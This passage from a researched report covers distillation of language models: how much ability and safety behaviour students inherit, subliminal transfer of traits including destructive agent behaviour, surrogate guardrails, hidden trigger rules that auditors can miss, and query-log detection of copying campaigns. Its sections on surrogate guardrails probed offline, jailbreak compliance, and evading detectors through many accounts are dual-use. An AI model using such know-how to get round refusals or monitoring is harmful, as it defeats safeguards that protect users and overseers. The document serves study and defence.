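| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The two Qwen 32B models make the fairest comparison because they started from the same base model. One was trained on R1's traces, while the other was trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and none of R1's traces, and solved far fewer of the AIME problems. Distillation was also cheap. DeepSeek put the computing cost of creating the training samples at about $10,000, out of $294,000 for R1 as a whole, excluding R1's base model. However, DeepSeek was copying its own model, so it could see every trace in full.

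Other researchers soon found that a student needs much less data than this. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 of R1's traces. Its score rose from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 48.9% to 57.0% on LiveCodeBench. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 traces from a Gemini model and raised the same student's AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Small differences between AIME scores mean little, because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. The two teams' starting scores for the same model differ by three problems.

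A small training set can still take many queries to build. Muennighoff and colleagues collected traces for 59,029 questions, then picked 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted, favoring those with long traces. The student trained on these scored 50.0%, compared with 36.7% when the 1,000 were picked at random. Training on all 59,029 gave 53.3%, which is not clearly better than 50.0%.

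Base models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, and DeepSeek also used more text and checked its answers, so these results alone don't show how much the traces contributed. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compared training one small student, Llama-3.2-3B, with and without traces. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student scored 0.8% before training and 3.4% after training on questions and final answers. After training on traces from GPT, Claude or Gemini models, it scored 52% to 55%. On the harder MATH test, training on final answers alone raised the score from 1% to 11%, and training on traces raised it to 12% to 16%.

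The arithmetic result probably overstates what the student learned. The untrained model scored below 1%, which suggests that it was not answering in the format the test expected, so some of the gain may come from learning to set out its work. The modest gain on harder problems fits the 2023 warning that a weak base model limits what imitation can achieve.

### New ability, or ability drawn out

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their student had already learned to reason from the large amount of reasoning in its pre-training data, and that the 1,000 traces only activated this ability. Their data support this, since a grader judged only 53.6% of the traces correct. Hu, Lu and colleagues, in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, also report notable gains from fewer than 920 examples. So few examples seem unlikely to teach much mathematics to a student that didn't already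 know it.

Li and colleagues tested the idea by damaging their traces in different ways before training on them. They used 4,618 traces from an open reasoning model, QwQ, and averaged the student's scores on four mathematics tests:

| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
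| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5 |

Traces with wrong answers produced two-thirds of the gain that correct traces did. The student can't have learned the right answers from them, so it must have learned a way of working and applied it to mathematics it had already learned. The order of the steps mattered much more than their accuracy. In a correct trace, a model tries an approach, checks it, finds a problem and goes back, and shuffling the steps destroys that sequence.

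Experiments by Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that distillation can also add something new. They measured pass@k, the probability that a model answers a question correctly at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

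Pass@k is the share of questions that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a question 1% of the time has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so a rise in pass@k for a large $k$ means that the model has improved on questions that it used to solve very rarely or never. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation raised pass@k for large $k$ more than reinforcement learning did, although reinforcement learning usually did more for accuracy on the first attempt. Questions that a model never solves look the same on this measure as questions that it solves once in 10,000 attempts, so some of the ability that distillation seemed to add may have been present beforehand.

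*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* examined the internals of Qwen models and found reasoning-related features that existed only in the distilled versions. Training had evidently changed how these models represent their reasoning, but a new feature does not necessarily let a model solve a new kind of problem.

The most likely explanation is that a few thousand traces mostly teach a capable student to use what it already knows, and that hundreds of thousands also teach it new methods. The student trained on 800,000 samples scored 72.6% on AIME, against 50.0% for the student trained on 1,000, but they had different teachers, which may account for some of the gap. A rival with a strong base model may therefore need very few traces to copy abilities from a provider's model.

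### How much of the gain is style

The word "style" means two things in this research. Student models in 2023 copied the style of ChatGPT's answers, such as its lists and tone, which did not make them more accurate. Student models in 2025 copied a style of working through problems, which can change whether they solve them.

In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) built artificial traces that reproduced the structure and wording of successful reasoning. Student models trained on these traces did about as well as those trained on a reasoning model's real traces, and even artificial traces altered to reach wrong answers improved performance. Lippmann and Yang conclude that distilled reasoning relies heavily on surface patterns.

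Copying the teacher's wording is not enough to improve the student's reasoning. When Li and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the reasoning steps, the student used words like "wait" 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, yet its average score fell to 53.5, below where it had started. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student of R1 used logical connectors and human-sounding phrases about as often as R1 did. That resemblance is evidence of imitation, but by itself it is only weak evidence that the student reasons as well as R1.

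A student can also copy the length of its teacher's reasoning without learning when longer reasoning is useful. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compared 14 models and found that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning put more effort into problems that people find harder, with a correlation of 0.64. Distilled students largely lost this pattern. A distilled student may therefore mislead an auditor who uses it to study how its teacher reasons, even when the two get similar scores.

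### Why a trace is valuable to both users and copiers

With a reasoning trace, a user can look for the step where a model went wrong instead of seeing only its conclusion. A doctor or engineer who is responsible for a decision needs something they can check in this way, although a trace may leave out things that influenced the answer.

A reasoning trace is good training data because it is detailed. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, which carries at most 10 bits of information. The mathematical samples in DeepSeek's collection averaged about 6,100 tokens, and each token gives the student model an example of what to write next, given the work so far. Learning to go from one line of working to the next is much easier than learning to go straight from a hard question to its answer.

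Traces also contain mistakes and recoveries, which polished explanations leave out. When Li and colleagues trained a student on only the written-up solutions and their step-by-step explanations, without the reasoning, it performed worse than before training. That student could probably write such solutions already. A weaker student might learn more from them, so a provider that gives users only tidy explanations could still help copiers.

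The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on adversarial distillation describes reasoning traces as a prime target for copiers and notes that companies usually hide the full trace from users. The Forum represents leading AI developers, which have a commercial interest in preventing copying. Its account of the methods is still useful, because it concedes that people also use every one of them for harmless purposes:

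| Request | Ordinary use | Value to a copier |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how you reached an answer | Checking a result or learning a subject | Examples of reasoning to train on |
| Criticize and improve some reasoning | Reviewing a proof or an argument | Corrections to a student's own attempts |
| Grade an answer and give reasons | Evaluating another AI model | Standards for judging a student's work |
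| Answer a large set of varied prompts | Building a test or a data set | Pairs of questions and answers |
| Respond to prompts that another model has also answered | Comparing two models | A signal of how the student still differs from the teacher |

A university group that evaluates AI models could easily make all five kinds of request in one week, so the content of a single request rarely shows whether someone is copying a model. A provider that refused requests to explain, criticize or grade would also refuse much of the work researchers pay for.

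### What distillation contributes to leading open models

The experiments with Qwen and Llama students show what distillation can do in controlled conditions, but not how much of a leading open-weight model's ability came from a rival's outputs. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same base model twice, once with those outputs and once without, and keep everything else the same. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the developer's data or know its methods.

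People often rely on the gap in benchmark scores instead. SCSP, an American think tank, charts this gap in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026. On an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind in November 2025. SCSP argues for stronger action against distillation but acknowledges that such figures can't separate the effect of copying from that of China's own engineering. Release dates have the same weakness. A developer that releases an improved model soon after a rival's release may have copied from the rival's model, or may have been about to release its own anyway.

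Similar behavior is better evidence that one model learned from another than of how much ability it gained. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) proposes a way to score how closely two AI agents resemble each other when they use tools, including their wording, how they organize information and whether their actions match their stated reasoning. A close match could reveal that a developer trained a model on another model's outputs. It could not show how much ability the new model gained, since the student models of 2023 closely matched ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge.

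The evidence is thinnest for agentic skills, such as writing and debugging software over many steps. The Frontier Model Forum names these among copiers' targets, but DeepSeek's samples averaged only one exchange each, and the tests in these experiments used self-contained problems. An agent also has to respond to error messages and unexpected results, and success at competition mathematics is weak evidence of how well a student learns to do that from recorded text.

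### Why a student falls short of its teacher

A student's base model is one limit on what it can learn from a teacher. All of DeepSeek's students learned from the same samples, but the smallest solved 28.9% of the AIME problems and the Qwen 32B student solved 72.6%. The Llama student had more than twice as many parameters as that Qwen student but scored slightly lower, so what a base model learned in pre-training matters as well as its size.

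The range of prompts also limits what a student learns. It improves mainly on the kinds of task the prompts cover, and it can get worse at others, as the LLaMA models did on factual questions. Facts are especially hard to copy because an answer about one historical event teaches the student little about other events. Gudibande and colleagues also warn that training a student to give answers it lacks the knowledge to support may teach it to guess.

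The teacher's way of writing may not suit the student. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* found that training small models on a stronger model's polished solutions could make them worse at mathematics than training them on solutions they had written themselves. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, an online post about training models on other models' outputs, similarly argues that a model reasons poorly in a style it did not develop through its own training. It reports that Qwen models stopped using their usual formatting for mathematics after training on text from a Llama model.

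Finally, a student also learns its teacher's mistakes. Developers can filter out some of them by keeping only answers they have checked and found correct, as DeepSeek did. To do much better than its teacher, the student needs another source of feedback, such as rewards from reinforcement learning after distillation.

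## Whether safety behaviour is copied along with ability

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Anthropic argues that illicit copies are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", and the Frontier Model Forum expects them to learn "little, if any" of the original's safety training. Neither published a test of this claim. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that students often become less safe, but only partly because they imitate a teacher.

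A student's refusals can come from the model it starts from, from refusals among the teacher's answers, or from safety training that its developer adds afterwards. If the copier collects only answers about mathematics or code, the student has no refusals to imitate. Some providers also run a guardrail, a separate filter that checks the model's inputs or outputs. The copier doesn't receive this filter, but it may affect the answers they collect.

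### Training on ordinary answers

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained a Llama 3 model on 25,000 answers that a medical model, Meditron-7B, had given to ordinary medical questions. The attack cost about $12. They then sent 50 harmful requests to the trained model (the student), Meditron-7B (the teacher) and the original Llama 3. A safety classifier flagged 86% of the student's replies as unsafe, 66% of the teacher's and 46% of the original Llama 3's. On 5,000 machine-written requests, the figures were 65%, 49% and 48%.

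The student clearly became less safe, but the study is weak evidence that it copied Meditron's skill without its safety behaviour. On one standard measure of similarity, the student's answers to harmless questions were less like Meditron's than Llama 3's were before training (0.42 against 0.50). Meditron was also a poor example of caution, giving unsafe replies to 33 requests. The student replied unsafely to all of those and to ten more. The classifier is also doubtful, since it flagged 66% of Meditron's replies as unsafe, although Jahan and Sun counted only 14% as real answers to the request.

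Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, started with students that already refused most harmful requests. They trained each one on about 15,000 harmless instructions, using both reference answers and the full probabilities of a larger model from the same family. They did this once with the chat format, which marks where each speaker's turn begins, and once with plain text. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, on the benchmark where each student lost most:

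| Student and benchmark | Before training | Reference answers only, chat format | With a teacher, chat format | With a teacher, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |

For Gemma and Qwen, training without a teacher reduced safety as much as distillation did. Most of their decline therefore came from further training on ordinary instructions, which can weaken refusals no matter who wrote the answers. Only Llama's safety declined clearly more with a teacher.

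The format also mattered, and the combination of the student's and teacher's formats seems to have mattered more than the student's alone. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench reached 51% when both used the chat format, but stayed between 17% and 18% when only one did. Budathoki and colleagues, who report these figures, attribute the damage mainly to the student's format.

DeepSeek's distilled students learned mathematics and code well from R1's reasoning traces but lost some safety. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that distillation from R1 made a model less safe in every test. The loss was much smaller in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), where the six students identified risky content with 74.0% accuracy on average, against 76.2% for the models they started from. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points to a possible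 cause. DeepSeek gave R1 a round of reinforcement learning for safety, based on 106,000 labeled prompts, but documented no such training for the students.

Developers can repair much of this damage with more safety training, so a copy's safety depends heavily on whether they choose to do it. In the Chinese-language tests, such training raised the students' accuracy to 83.1%, above where they had started. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a method in which a model generates its own safety training data. The method cut a combined score for unsafe responses from 19.6% to 4.5% for Qwen3-8B, itself a distilled model, and kept its reasoning scores close to the original.

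Refusals are also only one part of safety, and a distilled model can be safer in some ways and less safe in others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-trained ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models were slightly more toxic (20.3% against 17.7%) and stereotyped about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%). But under one attack designed to extract private information, they leaked it 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the instruction-trained models.

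### Training on refusals

Training a student on a safer model's answers to harmful requests may not make the student safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three students on its answers. They measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to other harmful requests, and the rate for o1-mini was 3.1%.

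| Student | Before training | Trained on all of o1-mini's answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training, the increases for Gemma and Qwen held up, but the one for Llama was not statistically significant.

o1-mini's answers probably explain this. Another model classed 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which engage with a sensitive subject without giving dangerous help. A student that imitates boundary answers may learn to engage without learning where to stop. When Zhang and colleagues removed the boundary answers, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before training. So a student can learn refusals from a teacher, at least when they are short and unambiguous. All three students also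 got worse at school arithmetic, and removing the boundary answers did not prevent that.

Safety behaviour is harder to copy through reasoning traces. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined why models trained on safe responses from DeepSeek-R1 still produced harmful ones. In many traces, R1 did not identify the request as harmful, or did so but still discussed the harmful material. Removing every trace with a risky pattern would have left 6.6% of the data.

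A cleaner test would train two copies of the same student on the same ordinary answers and add the teacher's refusals for only one of them. Without such a test, the evidence supports a modest version of the claim by Anthropic and the Forum. A copier can't count on the student inheriting the teacher's refusals, and copying may weaken those the student already had, but many refusals survive, and the copier can add more.

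### What government tests of Chinese models show

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. CAISI tested them with a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their task.

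The gap in safety is large, but CAISI's comparison doesn't show that distillation caused it, because the finished models came from different companies and had different pre-training and safety training. A developer that did little safety training would get a similar result without copying anyone. As with ability, only training the same model with and without outputs from American models could isolate the effect of distillation.

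The Chinese-language tests are another reason for doubt. The six students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 averaged 74.0%, and all seven models, including R1 itself, averaged 73.6%. If these are simple averages, R1 scored about 71%, slightly worse than the students' average.

### Traits that nobody can see in the data

A student can also pick up a trait that does not appear in its training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a language model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Training on numbers from a model with harmful tendencies could pass on those tendencies too.

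The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A theorem in the paper helps to explain why. Suppose both start from the same weights $\theta$, and a little training gives the teacher the trait by moving its weights a small distance $\epsilon$ in a direction $u$. Let $J(x)$ be the table of rates at which the model's outputs for input $x$ change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by about $\epsilon J(x)u$. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ towards those outputs, using squared error as its loss, its weights move by:

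$$\Delta = \eta\,\epsilon\, J(x)^\top J(x)\,u$$

The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is:

$$u \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\epsilon\,\lVert J(x)u \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so to a first approximation the student never moves against the teacher's direction on any input. If the overlap is positive, the student moves partly towards the trait, even when $x$ is a list of numbers. If the student had started from different weights, its table of rates would differ from the teacher's and the overlap could have either sign. The theorem covers one small step on the teacher's full outputs, so it doesn't predict how strongly a trait will pass through thousands of steps on sampled text.

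Later experiments found that the effect was fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in open models with LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The size of this addition is called its rank. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not pass at all. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

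The student's instructions mattered just as much. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instruction in every example. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favorite animals when tested with the same instruction. With no instruction, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% before training. Switching off the addition only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. A developer who tests a student with different instructions from those used in training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

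It is unclear how far this applies to the GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal in the data to the tokens where teacher and student would predict differently, and leaving those tokens out of training eliminated the effect.

Abilities may transfer the same way. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher on questions from a science test, then trained a smaller Qwen model on number lists the teacher wrote. The student's score on a separate set of science questions rose from 50.0% to 56.3%, while numbers from a teacher without that training lowered it to 47.4%. The student did not share the teacher's starting weights, so this would be an exception to the pattern Cloud and colleagues found. Gemma students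 gained almost nothing on the same test, so the result needs repeating.

The main safety risk is to developers who distill from a model with the same base as their student. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) weakened a teacher's safety and found that the weakness could pass to students through harmless-looking data. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that students of destructive agents became more destructive when their instructions were ambiguous. They mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions, acting destructively on 0% to 3% of protected tasks in nearly every setting and 14.1% in one. Inspecting the training data would not have revealed the problem, so developers need to test the behavior of both teacher and student. A competitor copying a closed model usually starts from a different base and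 is less likely to inherit such traits.

### Approximating only the safety decision

A surrogate can also imitate only a system's decisions about what to refuse. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) fitted a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to the safety behavior of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They used one training set of 3,600 prompts and another of 4,200, and spent less than $85 on queries. They probably made more queries than there were prompts in the sets, because the training also generated new prompts.

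The headline result, a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, comes from multiple-choice questions about ethical values, so it does not measure how closely the surrogates copy the target's refusals. The surrogates told harmful prompts from harmless ones fairly well, with F1 scores from 0.82 to 0.89. The ChatGPT surrogate had learned much of what ChatGPT treats as harmful but was considerably less strict. On one set of jailbreak prompts, a judge gave its replies an average harm score of 0.375, compared with 0.17 for ChatGPT's. The surrogate also could not separate the target model's own refusals from those of an outside filter, because users see only the combined result.

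Someone with access to a model's weights can be more precise. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training in effect builds a classifier into a model, and they approximate that classifier using part of the model itself.

A provider could look for errors by running millions of requests through a surrogate of this kind, picking out those where its decision looks wrong or changes with a harmless rewording, and checking them on the real system. An outside auditor could use the same method to look for groups of users whose ordinary medical or legal questions the system tends to refuse. An attacker could also study the surrogate offline, where the provider can't see the attempts or limit their number. Because this can be done cheaply, a provider shouldn't rely on keeping its refusal rules secret. Both the auditor and the attacker would still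 have to check their findings on the real system.

### Behavior that the target never showed

A model can keep abilities that its answers never reveal. Developers use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but these usually only suppress it, and a little further training can bring it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied what happens when a student learns from such a model.

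They first trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages:

- One student was the bilingual model itself. Its outputs became almost identical to the English-only model's, but when the researchers then trained it on Korean, it relearned the language quickly.
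- The other student started from random weights. It matched the same outputs but relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, which had never seen any.

The two students gave nearly the same answers but differed in what they could easily be made to do. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result. Lee and colleagues then suppressed a skill in a teacher with ordinary unlearning methods. Students with random starting weights relearned the skill much more slowly than the teacher did, because it had mostly failed to transfer to them.

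Training a student from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. If $\theta$ is the suppressed model's weights and $N$ is random noise, the student starts from:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the old model, which makes the skill harder to recover but means the repair takes more computation. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained without the unwanted data, using 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining. It worked less well on a real model with 2 billion parameters. Unlearning knowledge related to weapons lowered that model's score on a general knowledge test by about five percentage points, and other methods had a similar trade-off.

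A provider can use this method to make its own small models safer, but it gives little protection against copying. A copier normally starts from a capable base model, which may have learned the dangerous material in its own pre-training.

Lee and colleagues' result limits what an auditor can learn from a surrogate. Suppose two models return identical outputs to every query the auditor sends, but one has a hidden ability or a secret rule. The auditor would train on the same data in both cases and get the same surrogate, apart from randomness in training. No test of the surrogate can then show which model it came from.

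Sending more queries helps only if some of them trigger the behavior. If a model misbehaves on a fraction $q$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random queries all miss it is:

$$(1-q)^n$$

If a behavior appears once in a million inputs, 100,000 random queries would miss it about 90% of the time. If none of the queries triggers the behavior, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that it occurs on fewer than about 3 in 100,000 inputs. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could still misbehave about 300 times daily. And if somebody has hidden the behavior behind a secret phrase, random queries may never contain that phrase.

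Mansurov and colleagues tested this kind of secret rule. They trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a certain combination of ordinary words, which the teachers did at least 99% of the time. They then trained students on the teachers' answers to general instructions, without any examples of the rule. These students refused only 1.1% of requests containing the combination on average, compared with 0.75% before training. Students trained on the teachers' full probabilities for the same instructions refused 57.5% on average, and one refused 85.5%. The rule had slightly changed the teachers' probabilities on ordinary requests, even where it had no visible effect on their text.

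Full probabilities might therefore let an auditor build a surrogate that contains a hidden rule. The auditor would still need to guess the secret words or find them inside the surrogate, a step the experiment did not include. All the students came from the same model families as their teachers, so an auditor of a closed model might not have a suitable student. An auditor who sees only the target's text has to think of inputs that could trigger the behavior and send them to the target itself. Finding an ability that no prompt brings out, like the bilingual model's Korean, requires access to the model's internals or permission to train it further.

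## Telling copying from legitimate use in the query logs

A copier and an auditor can send the same requests, so a provider that wants to stop only the copier has to look at who is sending them, how often and through which accounts. Most public information about real copying campaigns comes from the US government and from companies that accuse rivals of copying them.

### What Anthropic reported

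In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5.

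The distillation chapter of Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers seven laboratories:

| Laboratory | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
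| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | No count | – |
| MiniMax | No count | – |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor basis for ranking. DeepSeek's figure comes to about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's daily average. Alibaba's June and September figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

Also, not every exchange becomes a training example. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected.

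Anthropic made all these attributions itself. In February it said it had relied on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. This is the right kind of evidence for identifying customers who hide their identity, but Anthropic has not published the logs, so outsiders can't check its conclusions.

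### The joint advisory and its dates

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the accusation official in a joint advisory on September 8. They said that six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, had distilled American models, extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work, and inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Query counts can't establish that, because they don't measure how much ability a student model gained.

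The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies gave no direct evidence that the government directed them.

The passage on DeepSeek contains a chronological error. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train its V3 and R1 models. But the twelve include Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month (Fortune, 2025), so it can't have used most of the listed models to train the original versions. DeepSeek later updated both, and the agencies may have meant the updated versions, but then the stated period is too short. The error makes this part of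 the advisory unreliable as evidence about how DeepSeek built the original R1, though it doesn't show that the accusation is false.

The list for Moonshot is flawed in a different way because it includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI released that model's weights for anyone to download and build on, so training on its outputs would not normally be adversarial distillation.

The advisory is not wholly independent of the companies either. One of its details, that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, also appears in Anthropic's February post.

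### Replies from the accused

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A year earlier, in September 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately training R1's underlying base model on OpenAI's outputs, in material accompanying the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. It conceded that the web pages it had collected contained answers written by OpenAI's models. That denial does not cover the campaigns Anthropic described in 2026.

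A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry had responded to an earlier accusation in the same way, denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center).

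The second half of that argument has some support. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) cites Elon Musk's courtroom admission that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models. But common use of a technique doesn't justify fake accounts, and the officials did not answer the specific claims about those accounts.

### What a detector can look for

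Early detectors looked for unnatural queries. In *PRADA* (2019), Mika Juuti and colleagues measured how far each new query from a client lay from the nearest earlier query that had received the same label. For ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. For many copying attacks they do not. A copier who searches for a boundary by repeatedly halving an interval, for instance, produces distances of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. PRADA calculated a standard statistic, $W$, which is close to 1 when numbers follow a bell curve, and raised an alarm when it fell too low:

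$$W < \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a threshold the provider chooses. PRADA detected every extraction attack known at the time, with no false alarms in its tests.

PRADA has two weaknesses that matter for today's models. It examines each client separately, so a copier can spread queries over many accounts. It also relies on copiers sending odd inputs, but people who copy by imitation can send ordinary photographs or questions. Explainers' queries do look odd, because LIME and sentence-deletion tests both send many altered copies of one input. A detector built on PRADA's principle could easily flag an auditor who uses these methods and miss a copier with a large collection of natural prompts.

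Providers of language models therefore look for patterns across many requests and accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent their traffic at coordinated times.

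The agencies recommend monitoring subscription use. A flat monthly fee is a bargain for anyone who uses the maximum every day, so copiers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them. The signs include usage far above normal for a subscription, new accounts that reach their limits immediately, and a single customer generating as much traffic as a large business.

Volume per account can be a poor guide, however. Dividing Anthropic's figures by the number of accounts and days gives these averages:

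| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Zhipu, cleaning reasoning traces | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |

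These averages assume that every account was active throughout, which is unlikely because providers ban accounts and copiers replace them. Even so, an account that sends six or 26 requests a day looks like an ordinary user. A university group running a benchmark of 3,000 questions in an afternoon would look far more suspicious. A provider can catch the first three campaigns only by connecting the accounts.

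Copiers try to hide those connections by buying access from proxy services, which resell American models in countries where their developers don't offer them. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to link a whole network to an organization before acting. It can also require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country.

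### The limit on watching queries alone

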